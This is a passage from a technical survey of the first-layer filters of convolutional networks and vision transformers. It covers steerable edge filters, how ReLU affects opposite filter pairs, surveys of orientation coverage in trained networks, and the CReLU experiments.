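Every weighted sum of the broad filters e0 and e90 is another first derivative with the same width of 120°, so adding them together does not produce a narrower filter. This matters most where edges meet. Perona, in *Deformable kernels for early vision*, considers the first derivative of a round Gaussian unsuitable for finding junctions because its orientation selectivity is poor, and prefers long, narrow filters. Freeman found that fourth-derivative filters could pick out both lines of a cross, whereas second-derivative filters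 got some of the orientations wrong. But he also found that the broader filters could pick out both lines if he squared and added the outputs of matching line and edge filters, then blurred the result across the image.

No finite set of basis filters can exactly steer the long filters that Perona prefers, or Gabor functions, even round ones, because their series of waves never ends. However, the later waves are usually weak. Perona proves that the best approximation with a given number of basis filters keeps the strongest waves, and that its error is the same at every angle. Applying his formula to a round Gabor edge filter with the product of s and f at 0.56, as before, shows that four basis filters capture 90% of its energy and six capture 98.5%, though longer patches need more.

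### Eight compass masks

Filters in a network are small grids of numbers rather than smooth functions. Freeman notes that steering still works, because sampling a steerable filter on a grid and then steering it gives the same result as steering it and then sampling it. But a small grid can be turned in more than one way, and the choice affects how many filters are needed.

The Sobel kernel is a standard edge filter with rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). Moving its outer weights around the centre, as with the earlier compass masks, gives eight masks from 0° to 315°. The 45° mask is the diagonal edge filter from the section on labelling.

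Four moves reverse every sign, so the masks from 180° to 315° are the negatives of those from 0° to 135°. That leaves at most four independent filters. All the masks are odd, with a zero in the centre and opposite weights in opposite positions, so four of the outer weights are enough to describe each one:

| Mask | Right | Upper right | Top | Upper left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
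| 45° | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 135° | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The rank of a set of filters is the number left after removing, one at a time, any filter that is a weighted sum of the others. These four masks have rank four. Subtracting half of the 45° mask from the 0° mask and adding half of the 135° mask gives a filter with 1 on the right, −1 on the left and zero everywhere else. Similar sums isolate each of the other three pairs of opposite positions. The four masks can therefore build every odd 3 × 3 filter, and no set of odd 3 × 3 filters can have a higher rank.

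If steering needs only two filters, it may seem odd that the rank is not two. Adding the 0° and 90° masks gives the rows (0, 2, 2), (−2, 0, 2) and (−2, −2, 0), which resemble the 45° mask but are not a multiple of it. Their cosine similarity, which is the same score as the one used earlier for matching masks, is

16 / √(24 × 12) = 0.943

The square of this number is 8/9, so one ninth of the 45° mask's energy lies outside the span of the other two masks.

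The difference arises because the corners are √2 pixels from the centre, while the sides are 1 pixel away. Moving weights from the sides to the corners therefore changes the filter's shape as well as its angle, whereas a true rotation changes only the angle. The Sobel kernel equals the horizontal offset x times a factor that depends only on distance from the centre (2 at the sides and 1 at the corners), so it is steerable with two filters. Its true 45° version is the sum above divided by √2.

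The eight masks have rank four, but almost all of their energy lies in two dimensions. The outer weights of the 0° mask follow 1.71 cos φ + 0.29 cos 3φ, where φ is the angle around the ring. The one-cycle wave contains 97% of the energy, and two basis filters reproduce it at every angle. The three-cycle wave accounts for the other two dimensions but only 3% of the energy.

Rank alone is weak evidence that a layer has learned to cover every direction. Nine random 3 × 3 filters almost certainly have rank nine, so their weighted sums include every possible 3 × 3 filter at every angle. A network with 64 greyscale filters of 7 × 7 weights, like the one Bertoni and colleagues trained, probably spans all 49 dimensions before training starts. AlexNet's 96 filters cannot span the 363 dimensions of an 11 × 11 colour patch, but a few broad edge filters would still be enough to steer a broad edge filter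 to any angle.

### What ReLU changes

Steering relies on negative outputs, but a ReLU sets them to zero. Suppose a layer has only the filters e0 and e90, and the gradient at some position is (−4, −3). After the ReLU, both outputs are zero, as they would be in a blank part of the image, so the next layer cannot recover the gradient from them.

Four is the smallest number of filters that can always recover a gradient. If only one filter responds to a gradient that is not at right angles to any of the filters, the next layer has one positive number from which to work out two unknowns. This is not enough, because a small change in the gradient at right angles to that filter's direction leaves every output the same. At least two filters must therefore respond to the gradient and, by the same argument, at least two to the opposite gradient. No filter without a bias responds to both, so there must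 be at least four filters.

Two opposite pairs reach this minimum, because, as in the earlier black-and-white example,

ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u

for every number u. With filters at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the gradient (−4, −3) gives outputs of 0, 0, 4 and 3. Subtracting the third output from the first gives −4, and subtracting the fourth from the second gives −3. The next layer can do these subtractions and the steering in one step, with weights of cos t, sin t, −cos t and −sin t.

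Four filters that are not in opposite pairs will give the same outputs for some different gradients. For example, if the fourth filter is at 250° instead of 270°, only the first filter responds to gradients between 340° and 360°, because an edge filter responds only to gradients within 90° of its own direction. The gradients (10, −1) and (10, −2) are both in this range, and both give outputs of 10, 0, 0 and 0.

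With five filters, opposite pairs are no longer necessary. If the filters are 72° apart, at least two respond to every gradient, and any two that respond are enough to recover it. Three filters 120° apart are too few, because only one filter responds to a gradient in half of all directions.

*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proves a general theorem that agrees with these results. A layer is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. A ReLU layer without biases is injective exactly when, for every input, the filters with outputs of zero or more before the ReLU span the whole input space. Outputs of exactly zero count because, for a vertical gradient for example, zeros from both horizontal filters show that the horizontal part is zero. If the input space has n dimensions, the layer needs at least 2n filters. Exactly 2n filters are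 enough only if they form n opposite pairs and one filter from each pair together span the space. The two filters in a pair may differ in strength.

For gradients, n is 2, so the theorem gives a minimum of four filters in two opposite pairs. The minimum is six for second-derivative line filters, where n is 3, and eight for the odd part of a 3 × 3 patch, where n is 4. The eight compass masks match this last minimum, since they consist of four opposite pairs and have rank four. Half of the masks would be redundant without a ReLU, but removing any of them would lose information when a ReLU is applied.

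Only functions that discard negative values entirely require extra filters. A leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values without setting them to zero, needs no more filters than steering does. However, Puthawala and colleagues point out that recovery becomes unstable if the function shrinks negative values too much.

### Biases, noise and neighbouring positions

Biases can prevent an opposite pair from recovering u. If both filters have a bias of −1, neither responds when u is between −1 and 1, so weak edges disappear. A filter with a negative bias can still be useful, since ReLU(u − 1) and ReLU(5 − u) together determine every value of u. Puthawala and colleagues are therefore too strict when they state that filters with negative biases never count towards injectivity. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) uses a more flexible rule, which counts a filter for a given input if its response reaches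 its threshold. For an opposite pair of equal strength, this means the two biases must add up to zero or more.

The spacing of the filters' directions also affects how much noise distorts the recovered gradient. Two opposite pairs whose directions differ by only 10° are enough in theory to recover the gradient exactly, but their outputs are so similar that noise can grow by a factor of about 8 when the next layer solves for the gradient. Pairs at right angles do not amplify the noise. Freeman spaces his basis filters evenly to limit noise amplification and for symmetry.

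More filters are needed if they have no particular arrangement. Puthawala and colleagues studied layers with independent, normally distributed weights and a very large number of input dimensions, n. Such a layer almost never preserves every input if it has 3.3n filters or fewer, and almost always does if it has at least 10.5n. Opposite pairs therefore require fewer filters, which is a reason to look for them in trained networks.

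The minimum of four filters applies when the gradient has to be available from the outputs at each position separately. In a convolutional layer, however, neighbouring windows overlap, and the next layer can combine their outputs. In an extreme case, the first layer could have no edge filters, only one filter with a single weight of 1 and another with a single weight of −1. At a stride of 1, these two preserve an entire greyscale image, and a later layer could calculate the gradient from neighbouring pixels.

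The same theorem limits whole layers. AlexNet's first layer turns 150,528 input values (224 × 224 × 3) into 290,400 outputs, slightly less than twice as many, so some different inputs must give identical outputs whatever the weights. These inputs need not look like photographs.

### Gaps between sampled directions

Sampled coverage can be calculated from the spacing between filters. With eight evenly spaced directions, neighbouring filters are 45° apart, so an edge is at most 22.5° from the nearest one. At that angle, a first-derivative filter gives cos 22.5° = 0.924 of its full response. With four directions, the misalignment can reach 45°, where the filter gives 0.707 of its full response. With sixteen, the misalignment is at most 11.25° and the filter gives at least 0.981.

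Narrowly tuned filters lose much more. The eleventh-derivative filter, which has a tuning width of 40°, keeps only 0.42 of its response when misaligned by 22.5°. We can therefore tell whether a gap in a histogram of preferred angles is serious only if we also know the tuning widths.

With eight evenly spaced line filters, the worst misalignment is 11.25°, half that of eight edge filters, because line orientations span 180° rather than 360°. But if bright and dark lines need separate filters, eight filters cover only four orientations, and the worst misalignment is 22.5°.

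Even when an edge is 22.5° from the nearest filter, the layer can measure its angle more precisely than that. For an edge at 20°, the first-derivative filter at 0° gives 0.940 of its full response and the one at 45° gives 0.906. Only one combination of gradient direction and strength fits both numbers, so the next layer can calculate the direction exactly. Perona warns that coarse sampling makes algorithms respond unequally to different directions, and this is a problem for any method that just picks the strongest filter. He instead interpolated between long, narrow filters and located edges with an error of about 1°.

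### Which arrangement training picks

Many arrangements of filters are adequate, and the algebra does not determine which one a network will learn. Two opposite pairs at 0° and 90° preserve the gradient, as do two opposite pairs at 20° and 110°, or five single filters spaced 72° apart. Rotating a whole set of ideal first-derivative filters by the same angle does not change its rank or its resistance to noise. Any preference for horizontal and vertical filters must therefore come from something else, such as the images, the pixel grid or the training procedure.

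Training also doesn't require a layer to preserve every gradient. A network that classifies photographs needs only the information that separates the classes, so it may work with fewer filters than the minimum. It may also learn many more filters than that, for instance because narrow filters at many angles leave later layers less to compute.

Whether a network can use the span of its filters depends on its design. In an ordinary first layer, every filter processes the same image, and the next layer can add their outputs with any weights. In a depthwise layer, each filter processes a different channel. Lindeberg and colleagues therefore caution that a network with depthwise layers never adds its depthwise filters together directly, and that the span describes the filters as a population, not the abilities of any single filter.

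## What surveys of trained filters have found

Researchers survey a first layer by sorting or measuring the filters of a trained network. This shows which filters the layer contains, but finding out why training produced them, or whether the network would do worse with different ones, requires experiments. Surveys have consistently found that oriented filters are common in networks trained on photographs, usually alongside colour filters. There is much less evidence about the angles of the oriented filters, because most researchers sort filters by eye rather than measuring them.

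### The InceptionV1 census

Few networks have been inspected as closely as InceptionV1, a photograph classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Its first layer has 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels and a stride of 2. In 2020, Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI sorted these filters by hand into Gabor filters, colour-contrast filters (which respond where one colour gives way to another) and an uncategorised remainder. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) report 28 Gabor filters, or 44% of the layer. *Distill*, a summary of the OpenAI work in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, puts the Gabor and colour-contrast filters together at 85%. These figures leave about 41% for colour contrast and 15% for the remainder.

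Olah's group found InceptionV1's first layer messier than the first layers of other networks, with many filters that only roughly fit their category. They guessed, but could not confirm, that the training signal, which travels backwards from the network's output, was too weak by the time it reached the first layer. InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, two techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

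The census recorded the filters' categories but not their angles, so it doesn't show how well the 28 filters cover the range of orientations. There are enough of them to cover it well. Even if they all came in opposite pairs, which share an orientation, they could have 14 different orientations spaced about 13° apart. But the filters also differ in stripe width and phase, so those with fine stripes, for example, could have a wide gap in orientation that a count of all 28 would not reveal.

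Dey and colleagues looked for orientation in the layer's outputs instead of its weights. They ran a million photographs through the network and recorded the outputs of all the filters at one random position in each. They then used independent component analysis, which looks for separate sources of variation in a set of measurements, and generated images to show what changed along each component. They tested the method on 28 artificial Gabor filters, and it recovered frequency, angle and phase, while the more common principal component analysis missed the angle. In InceptionV1's first layer, independent component analysis again found all three properties, along with four kinds of colour contrast.

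This supports the hand sorting, but not strongly, because Dey and colleagues interpreted the images by eye and already knew which properties to expect. They acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. The result also doesn't show how the angles are spaced, since a layer with filters at only four orientations would still vary in angle.

Sorting filters one at a time can miss features that several of them represent together. A later layer of InceptionV1 contains curve detectors, which respond to curved lines at particular angles. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that these detectors together cover all 360°, but Gorton (2024) found gaps between them in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. She trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's outputs as a sum of a few features chosen from a larger set. Some of these features matched the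 known curve detectors, while others responded to curves at angles in the gaps.

Gorton describes her paper as a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count. The curve detectors are also several layers deeper, so their gaps are not direct evidence about the first layer. But the same problem could affect a first-layer census. In the second layer, her method split one uncategorised unit into several features, including brightness gradients at various orientations. The uncategorised 15% of the first layer may likewise help detect edges.

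### Measured angles in a greyscale network

Bertoni and colleagues measured angles in their 2021 study, whose fitting method and thresholds appear in the section on labelling. They used greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes. Their network had eleven convolutional layers, and they studied 64 filters, each 7 × 7, in the second layer.

The layer in front had a single 11 × 11 filter, followed by a ReLU and batch normalisation. Bertoni and colleagues added it to imitate the relay station between the eye and the cortex, where cells respond to small spots. During training, this filter became a round spot with a surround of the opposite sign, and its correlation with the standard formula for such cells was 93.67%. Because the 7 × 7 filters act on this layer's output, each one covers 17 × 17 pixels of the photograph, which is more than half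 the photograph's width.

Bertoni and colleagues split the 48 filters with the best Gabor fits into edge filters and line filters, then sorted each group by angle. They described the angles in both groups as "quite evenly sampled" and said this would let the network detect small differences in orientation. Most of the filters had fine stripes, but a few had broad ones.

The 16 discarded filters make up a quarter of the layer. Leaving them out cannot have added any angles, so it does not weaken the claim that the layer has many different angles. But it could have hidden a cluster if several of them had similar orientations. Some of the discarded filters had more complex shapes and might have needed two labels or none.

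Bertoni and colleagues also gave no statistical test of evenness, which is hard to judge by eye. If n angles fall at random on a circle, the largest gap between neighbours has an average size of

(360°/n) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

If 24 edge filters had independent directions drawn uniformly from the full circle, the largest gap between neighbouring directions would average 57°, almost four times the even spacing of 15°. A largest gap of 30° would therefore be good evidence that something had spread the filters out, but a gap of 60° would be unsurprising for random directions.

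A different test can detect a preference for horizontal and vertical. It involves multiplying each orientation by four, so that 0° and 90° point the same way, and then averaging the results as arrows of length 1. If every filter is horizontal or vertical, the average has a length of 1. With 48 random orientations, it is longer than 0.25 only one time in 20. If 12 of the 48 filters were exactly horizontal or vertical and the other 36 were random, the average would be longer than 0.25 only about 57% of the time, so even a proper test on a layer this size could easily miss a substantial preference.

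Bertoni and colleagues' claim about angles also covers only the network with the additional layer. Without that layer, the network learned a mixture of round and oriented filters, which they show in a picture. They did train networks with different numbers of layers, and report that the filters behaved similarly in all of them.

Bertoni and colleagues also checked whether the filters' fitted angles mattered to how the network worked. After training, they froze the weights and added lateral connections that let each filter's output change the outputs of all 64 filters up to six pixels away. The network learned the strengths of these connections from the same classification task, with no information about angles. They then sorted the connections by the filters' fitted angles and corrected for the filters' fitted centres.

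Close to a line filter at 138°, the sorted connections favoured filters with about the same orientation. Further away, the favoured orientation turned gradually, along curves very close to circular arcs. Other researchers had found a similar pattern in photographs, where neighbouring edges tend to lie along smooth curves.

Such order would be unlikely if the fitted angles were arbitrary, so the check is good evidence for the labels. It doesn't show that the angles are evenly spaced, because connections between clustered filters could be just as orderly. The formula for the favoured orientation also adds vectors without first doubling their angles, a step that orientations require, so it can give wrong results for nearly horizontal lines. This probably made little difference for the filter at 138°, which is far enough from horizontal.

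### A billion small filters

*CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) is the largest collection of filters, with 1,464,797,156 from 21,436 layers of 647 trained networks. The networks performed 11 kinds of task and were trained on 71 datasets, though 355 of the networks were ImageNet classifiers. The collection contains only 3 × 3 filters, so it leaves out larger first-layer filters, such as those of AlexNet and the usual ImageNet versions of ResNet. It also treats the grid for each input channel as a separate filter, so a first-layer filter for colour images counts as three, and the collection loses the relation between its colours.

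Gavrikov and Keuper divided the weights in each filter by the filter's largest absolute weight, then applied principal component analysis. This method finds the pattern of nine weights that accounts for the most variation among the filters, then repeatedly finds the pattern that accounts for the most remaining variation. If the weights were independent random numbers, each of the nine patterns would account for about 11% of the variation.

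| Filters | First pattern | First three together | Last pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 40% | 70% | 2% |
| First layers | 26% | 53% | 5% |
| Random weights | 11% | 33% | 11% |

First-layer filters are thus more varied than filters in general, and together they use all nine dimensions, as random filters do.

The filters' angles cannot be determined from these percentages, because principal component analysis gives the same result for a layer that covers every direction evenly and a layer that has only four. A first-derivative edge filter at angle t has horizontal and vertical parts cos t and sin t. If the filters are spread evenly around the circle, the average square of each part is ½. The averages are also ½ if half of the filters are at 0° or 180° and the other half at 90° or 270°. Gavrikov and Keuper did not report angles, but the full collection is public, so someone could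 label its first-layer filters individually.

Gavrikov and Keuper found that first layers differ between networks more than many people had assumed. They divided each network's layers into tenths by depth and compared how strongly each pattern featured in the filters of different networks. Among classifiers, the largest differences were in the last layers and the first tenth. Among object detection networks, only the first tenth differed much. However, one tenth of a deep network contains several layers, and the comparison would also pick up differences unrelated to angle, such as a large number of filters close to zero. They found the most extreme examples of layers with many such filters in the first tenth.

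An earlier comparison, *Convergent Learning* (2015), also found similar kinds of filter with different details. All four of the networks it examined were trained on natural images and had oriented edge filters and blobs of colour in their first layers. In one network, the filters with the highest average outputs were black and blue, but this was not true of the other three. Gavrikov and Keuper's results are consistent with this. When they retrained a small ResNet from different random weights, the overall mix of filter shapes barely changed, although MobileNetV2, a smaller network, varied more.

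### First layers with little orientation

Not every trained first layer has oriented filters. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared an untrained network with networks trained on CIFAR-10 under four learning rules. The first-layer filters in all five looked like patches of opposing colours rather than oriented stripes.

The paper also scored each filter by dividing the highest peak of its Fourier spectrum by the spectrum's average. Filters from ordinary training averaged 1.99 and random ones 1.73, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The score is a crude measure of orientation, however, because a broad edge filter has a broad spectrum. The diagonal edge filter from the section on labelling is a perfect slope, yet it scores only 2.25 when the spectrum is measured by its magnitude on a 3 × 3 grid.

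Bertoni and colleagues used the same photographs and reached a seemingly conflicting result, but they made two changes that make oriented filters more common in the layer they studied. They removed the colour, so the network could not learn colour filters, and they added a layer that had already dealt with round spots. The 2026 result therefore limits how far their finding applies to ordinary colour networks, though it does not show that their angles were wrong.

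The training task also affects the first-layer filters. *Detecting Colorized Images via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) trained a network to tell real colour photographs from black-and-white ones that software had coloured. Almost all of its first-layer filters were sensitive to colour, and they had no apparent orientation. This makes sense, because the evidence for artificial colouring lies in local colour patterns, not in the outlines of objects. Gavrikov and Keuper found few differences between the filters of networks trained for different tasks, but they averaged over whole networks, which could hide an unusual first layer.

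*The Shape of Events* (2026), a more recent paper, compares several versions of the convolutional network ResNet-34 that have the same architecture but different training targets. It shows all 64 first-layer filters for each version and identifies Gabor-like edge detectors as one group. A version trained only to match another network's outputs had unusually smooth filters throughout the layer. A version also trained on ordinary class labels had filters much closer to those of a standard ResNet-34. These results add to the evidence that first layers vary, but they don't show whether the filters' angles vary, because the comparison measured how strongly weights were correlated, which indicates smoothness.

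### Patch filters in vision transformers

Many recent image networks are vision transformers, which first cut the image into square patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels wide. A layer called the patch embedding then multiplies each patch by learned weights. This is the same as a convolution whose stride equals its filter width, so researchers can inspect the weights in the same way as the first-layer filters of a convolutional network.

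*Quick ViTs* (Nordström, 2025) shows the first 16 principal components of the patch filters in trained transformers. The filters of DINOv2, trained without labels, look different from those of DeiT III, trained to classify. But each component is a weighted sum of many filters, so its stripes may not match the angle of any individual filter. The pictures are therefore better evidence about the filters' linear span than about which orientations the individual filters sample.

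For a transformer, the span may be the more useful of the two. No ReLU follows the patch embedding, so negative outputs are kept and later layers can combine the filters freely. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, point out that the channels carrying information between a transformer's blocks have no privileged set of axes. In principle, rotating those axes and adjusting the other weights to match would change every patch filter without changing what the network does. Counting the angles of individual patch filters would give different results for equivalent networks.

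Mohan and colleagues instead tested how transformers respond to gratings. Their 720 images combined 36 orientations, spaced 5° apart, with four phases and five stripe widths. They measured responses at nine depths, starting from the first transformer block, whose output already mixes information from different patches. To decide whether a unit was selective, they compared its score with scores calculated after shuffling the orientation labels.

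In five families of transformer, orientation-selective units were most common in the early to middle blocks, although the MAE family also had many in its deepest blocks. A unit's response above baseline typically fell to half its peak at 15° to 40° from the preferred angle, giving a full width of 30° to 80°, a range that includes the 40° typical of simple cells. The training method most strongly influenced how deep into the network orientation remained prominent.

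These results show that orientation tuning also appears in networks whose first stage is not a conventional convolutional layer. They include the number of selective units and the sharpness of their tuning, but do not show whether the preferred angles are evenly spread. The method squares and adds the responses to different phases, so it does not show which side of an edge a unit prefers.

### How finely a filter can express an angle

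The filters in these surveys range from 3 × 3 to 11 × 11 and beyond. Even the small ones can represent more than a few angles, because their weights are not limited to on or off. If they were, the size of the grid would limit the number of angles. A straight line of pixels through the centre ends at two opposite border pixels, so a 3 × 3 grid, which has 8 border pixels, would allow only 4 lines. A 7 × 7 grid would allow 12, and an 11 × 11 grid 20.

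Learned weights can take any value, so even a 3 × 3 edge filter can point in any direction. For example, the filter with rows (−0.81, 0.17, 1.16), (−0.98, 0, 0.98) and (−1.16, −0.17, 0.81) has a direction of 10°. Because the grid does not restrict the angles, if a survey of 3 × 3 filters finds only multiples of 45°, either training produced only those angles or the labelling method could not return any others.

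A filter's size limits how narrowly it can be tuned to one orientation. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with three rows of (−1, 0, 1) can be enlarged by continuing its stripes, so that each row of the 7 × 7 version is (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1). One bright and one dark stripe together are 4 pixels wide. The table shows the full range of angles over which each filter gives at least half of its peak response to a grating with the same stripe width.

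| Filter size | Lines of whole pixels | Tuning width | Orientations needed | Typical label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4 | 98° | 2 | 6.0° |
| 7 × 7 | 12 | 40° | 5 | 2.6° |
| 11 × 11 | 20 | 25° | 8 | 1.6° |

The fourth column gives the number of evenly spaced orientations needed for every such grating to produce at least half the peak response in some filter. A layer of 3 × 3 filters needs two, while a layer of 11 × 11 filters needs eight. A 40° gap between neighbouring orientations is therefore harmless for 3 × 3 filters but serious for 11 × 11 filters. These figures ignore which side of an edge is brighter and assume that the filters fill their grids, which many learned filters do not.

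The last column shows how noise in the weights affects the gradient angle of a plain slope. If the noise has a tenth of the slope's energy, the typical error in the angle, in radians, is √0.1 divided by the width of the filter in pixels. For a 3 × 3 filter this is 6°, which would blur a sharp cluster of angles but would not make evenly spread filters look clustered.

Filter size also affects how people sort filters by eye. Alekseev and Bobe (2019) present AlexNet's first layer, which has 11 × 11 filters, as an example of one with mostly Gabor-like filters, and a grid of that size has room for several stripes. A 3 × 3 filter cannot hold a full cycle of the 4-pixel pattern, so it looks like a simple slope or bar. Someone counting Gabor filters by eye could therefore find many in AlexNet and few in a network with 3 × 3 filters, even if both networks had the same range of angles.

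## What near-copies and opposite pairs reveal

Angle labels don't show how much a layer's filters repeat each other. Two filters labelled 90° may be copies, opposites, or filters that share little except the angle. Comparing their weights helps tell these cases apart. Researchers who did this found few close copies but many opposite pairs in the first layers of convolutional networks.

### Measuring overlap

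The basic measure is cosine similarity, which the section on labelling used to match filters to compass masks. Here it compares all the weights of two filters, including every colour grid. Copies score 1, even if one is stronger than the other, and exact negatives score −1. For two ideal first-derivative edge filters, the score is the cosine of the angle between their directions, so filters 20° apart score 0.94.

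The sign of the similarity matters because a filter's near-copy and its opposite respond to different edges after a ReLU. Taking the absolute value would put both in the same class.

Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, searched for opposites by finding each filter's most negative partner, which is the filter in the same layer with the lowest similarity to it. Any large set of random filters contains some fairly negative partners by chance, so the result needs a baseline. For independent, normally distributed weights, the typical (median) values are these:

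| Layer | Weights per filter | Typical most negative partner |
|---|---|---|
| 96 colour filters, 11 × 11 | 363 | −0.13 |
| 64 colour filters, 7 × 7 | 147 | −0.19 |
| 64 colour filters, 3 × 3 | 27 | −0.43 |
| 64 greyscale filters, 3 × 3 | 9 | −0.71 |

A partner at −0.6 would therefore be remarkable in a layer like AlexNet's but ordinary in a layer of 3 × 3 greyscale filters.

This baseline is too easy to beat, because trained filters are usually smooth. Neighbouring weights in a smooth filter are similar, so it has fewer independent weights than its size suggests, and its most negative partner will be more negative by chance than the baseline predicts. Finding each filter's most positive partner as well provides a check, because smoothness alone moves both extremes away from zero by the same amount, while opposite pairs affect only the negative one.

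Cosine similarity compares two filters at a time. Rank describes the whole set, but it counts a faint pattern as much as a strong one. Effective rank corrects this. Principal component analysis, without subtracting the average filter, gives the energy λ of the whole set along each of its main patterns. One common definition is then

effective rank = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The effective rank is 4 if four patterns share the energy equally, and close to 1 if one pattern has nearly all of it. Sign doesn't affect the effective rank, so an opposite pair counts as one dimension.

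The last tool is a histogram of the filters' angles, compared with one expected from random angles. If n edge filters point in independent random directions and the histogram has eight bins of 45°, the expected number of empty bins is 8 × (7/8)ⁿ. This is 2.1 for ten filters and 0.2 for 28, so an empty bin in a small layer could easily be due to chance.

### A layer of twelve filters

A hypothetical layer shows how these measures can give different results. It has ten ideal first-derivative edge filters and two line filters with bright centres, all scaled to the same energy.

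| Filter | Number | Orientation | Most negative partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, direction 0° | 3 | 90° | −1 (180°) |
| Edge, direction 180° | 2 | 90° | −1 (0°) |
| Edge, direction 90° | 2 | 0° | −1 (270°) |
| Edge, direction 270° | 1 | 0° | −1 (90°) |
| Edge, direction 45° | 1 | 135° | −1 (225°) |
| Edge, direction 225° | 1 | 135° | −1 (45°) |
| Vertical line | 1 | 90° | 0 |
| Horizontal line | 1 | 0° | 0 |

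The edge filters cover six of the eight directions, missing 135° and 315°. Both missing directions belong to edges that run at 45°, so the edge filters cover three of the four orientations, and no line filter runs at 45° either.

The lack of edge filters along one diagonal is weak evidence that the layer avoids it, because ten random directions leave about two of eight bins empty on average. If the filters come in opposite pairs, the evidence is weaker still, because ten filters then amount to only five choices of orientation. Five random choices among four orientations leave 4 × (3/4)⁵ = 0.95 of them empty on average. Eight of the ten edge filters are horizontal or vertical, but this is no more conclusive as evidence of a preference. If the ten directions were random and independent, at least eight would fall in those four bins about one time in 18.

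The missing orientation is a gap only in the directions the filters sample. The filters at 0° and 90° can be combined to give the first derivative in any direction, and the opposite pairs preserve this information after the ReLU. Any two of the layer's three kinds of opposite pair would be enough to preserve it. However, the two line filters cannot be steered to the diagonals, because the layer has no filter like the xy term described earlier.

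The layer has rank 4, with two dimensions for edges and two for lines. The energies along its four patterns are 6.41, 3.59, 1.33 and 0.67, so its effective rank is 144/56.2, or 2.6. If filters with the same direction are exact copies, removing the duplicates leaves eight different filters, which give eight different outputs after the ReLU. An effective rank of 2.6 therefore doesn't mean that nine of the twelve filters are unnecessary.

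### Opposite pairs in trained networks

Shang and colleagues applied their measure to AlexNet, a network from 2012. Each first-layer filter and its most negative partner looked like the same pattern with light and dark swapped. The histogram of these pairs' similarities was centred on negative values, while the one for random filters was centred only slightly below zero. This difference shrank steadily over the next four convolutional layers.

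Olah's group reported the same thing in 2020, writing that Gabor filters in InceptionV1 and other vision models almost always come in pairs with opposite weights. They judged this by looking at the filters and did not publish a similarity score.

Shang and colleagues suspected that the network learned both versions because the ReLU discards negative outputs. They tested this by supplying the second version automatically. Their concatenated ReLU, or CReLU, turns each filter output u into two numbers:

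CReLU(u) = (max(u, 0), max(−u, 0))

An output of 4 becomes (4, 0) and an output of −4 becomes (0, 4). One learned filter now replaces an opposite pair, so a layer can have half as many filters and still output the same number of channels. Several other groups independently proposed similar functions at about the same time.

If the ReLU caused the pairs, they should disappear from a network trained with CReLU. They did disappear when Shang and colleagues used CReLU in the first four layers of an ImageNet classifier. In all four layers, the similarities between filters and their most negative partners were distributed like those of random filters. This is better evidence than the AlexNet histogram alone, because smoothness could explain some of the negative similarities in AlexNet, but filters learned from photographs should be smooth with CReLU too.

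Accuracy also improved. The table shows the percentage of test images classified wrongly. The CIFAR figures are averages over ten training runs, and the ImageNet figures use one central crop of each image. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network | Images | Layers changed | ReLU | CReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-style | CIFAR-10 | first only, half the filters | 6.90 | 6.45 |
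| VGG-style | CIFAR-100 | first only, half the filters | 30.27 | 28.43 |
| ConvPool-CNN-C | CIFAR-10 | all but the last, half the filters | 10.20 | 9.44 |
| ConvPool-CNN-C | CIFAR-100 | all but the last, half the filters | 38.52 | 36.20 |
| All-CNN-B | ImageNet | first four, same number of filters | 41.81 | 39.82 |

The VGG-style network made fewer errors on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 32 first-layer filters than with 64 (first two rows). Changing the third and fifth layers as well did not reduce the CIFAR-10 error further, and it lowered the CIFAR-100 error only to 27.67%. On ImageNet, changing more than the first four layers gave slightly worse results. Both patterns fit the finding that opposite pairs are most common near the input.

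CReLU wasn't the only difference between the networks, however. In the VGG-style network, Shang and colleagues also reduced dropout after the first layer, so that training randomly switched off 10% of its outputs instead of 30%. The ImageNet network with CReLU had 10.1 million weights, compared with 9.4 million in the original. The results show that half of the first-layer filters can be removed if CReLU supplies the negatives of the rest, but not how much of the improvement came from removing the pairs.

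A much smaller network shows why one filter of an opposite pair may not be enough. In *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023) trained a network with a single filter to measure the width of a pulse, a raised or lowered stretch in the middle of a one-dimensional signal. The network succeeded when all the pulses were brighter than their background but failed when some were darker. They showed that, under mild assumptions, no choice of weights would have worked for the mixed pulses.

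The reason lies in how the successful network measured the width. Its filter produced a positive peak at the left edge of a bright pulse and a negative peak at the right edge, and the heights of both depended on the contrast. A small positive bias raised the whole output, so after the ReLU the negative peak became a dip down to zero. The dip's depth always equaled the bias, so the network could measure the width from its position alone. The final weights excluded the left half of the signal, where the positive peak was. With a dark pulse the peak and the dip change places, so the dip is excluded and the output depends on the contrast instead.

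Adding a second convolutional layer fixes this, while adding filters to the first layer helps only to some extent. The example therefore shows that a single edge filter can respond very differently to the two sides, but not that adding the opposite filter always fixes the problem.

### How InceptionV1 uses the pairs

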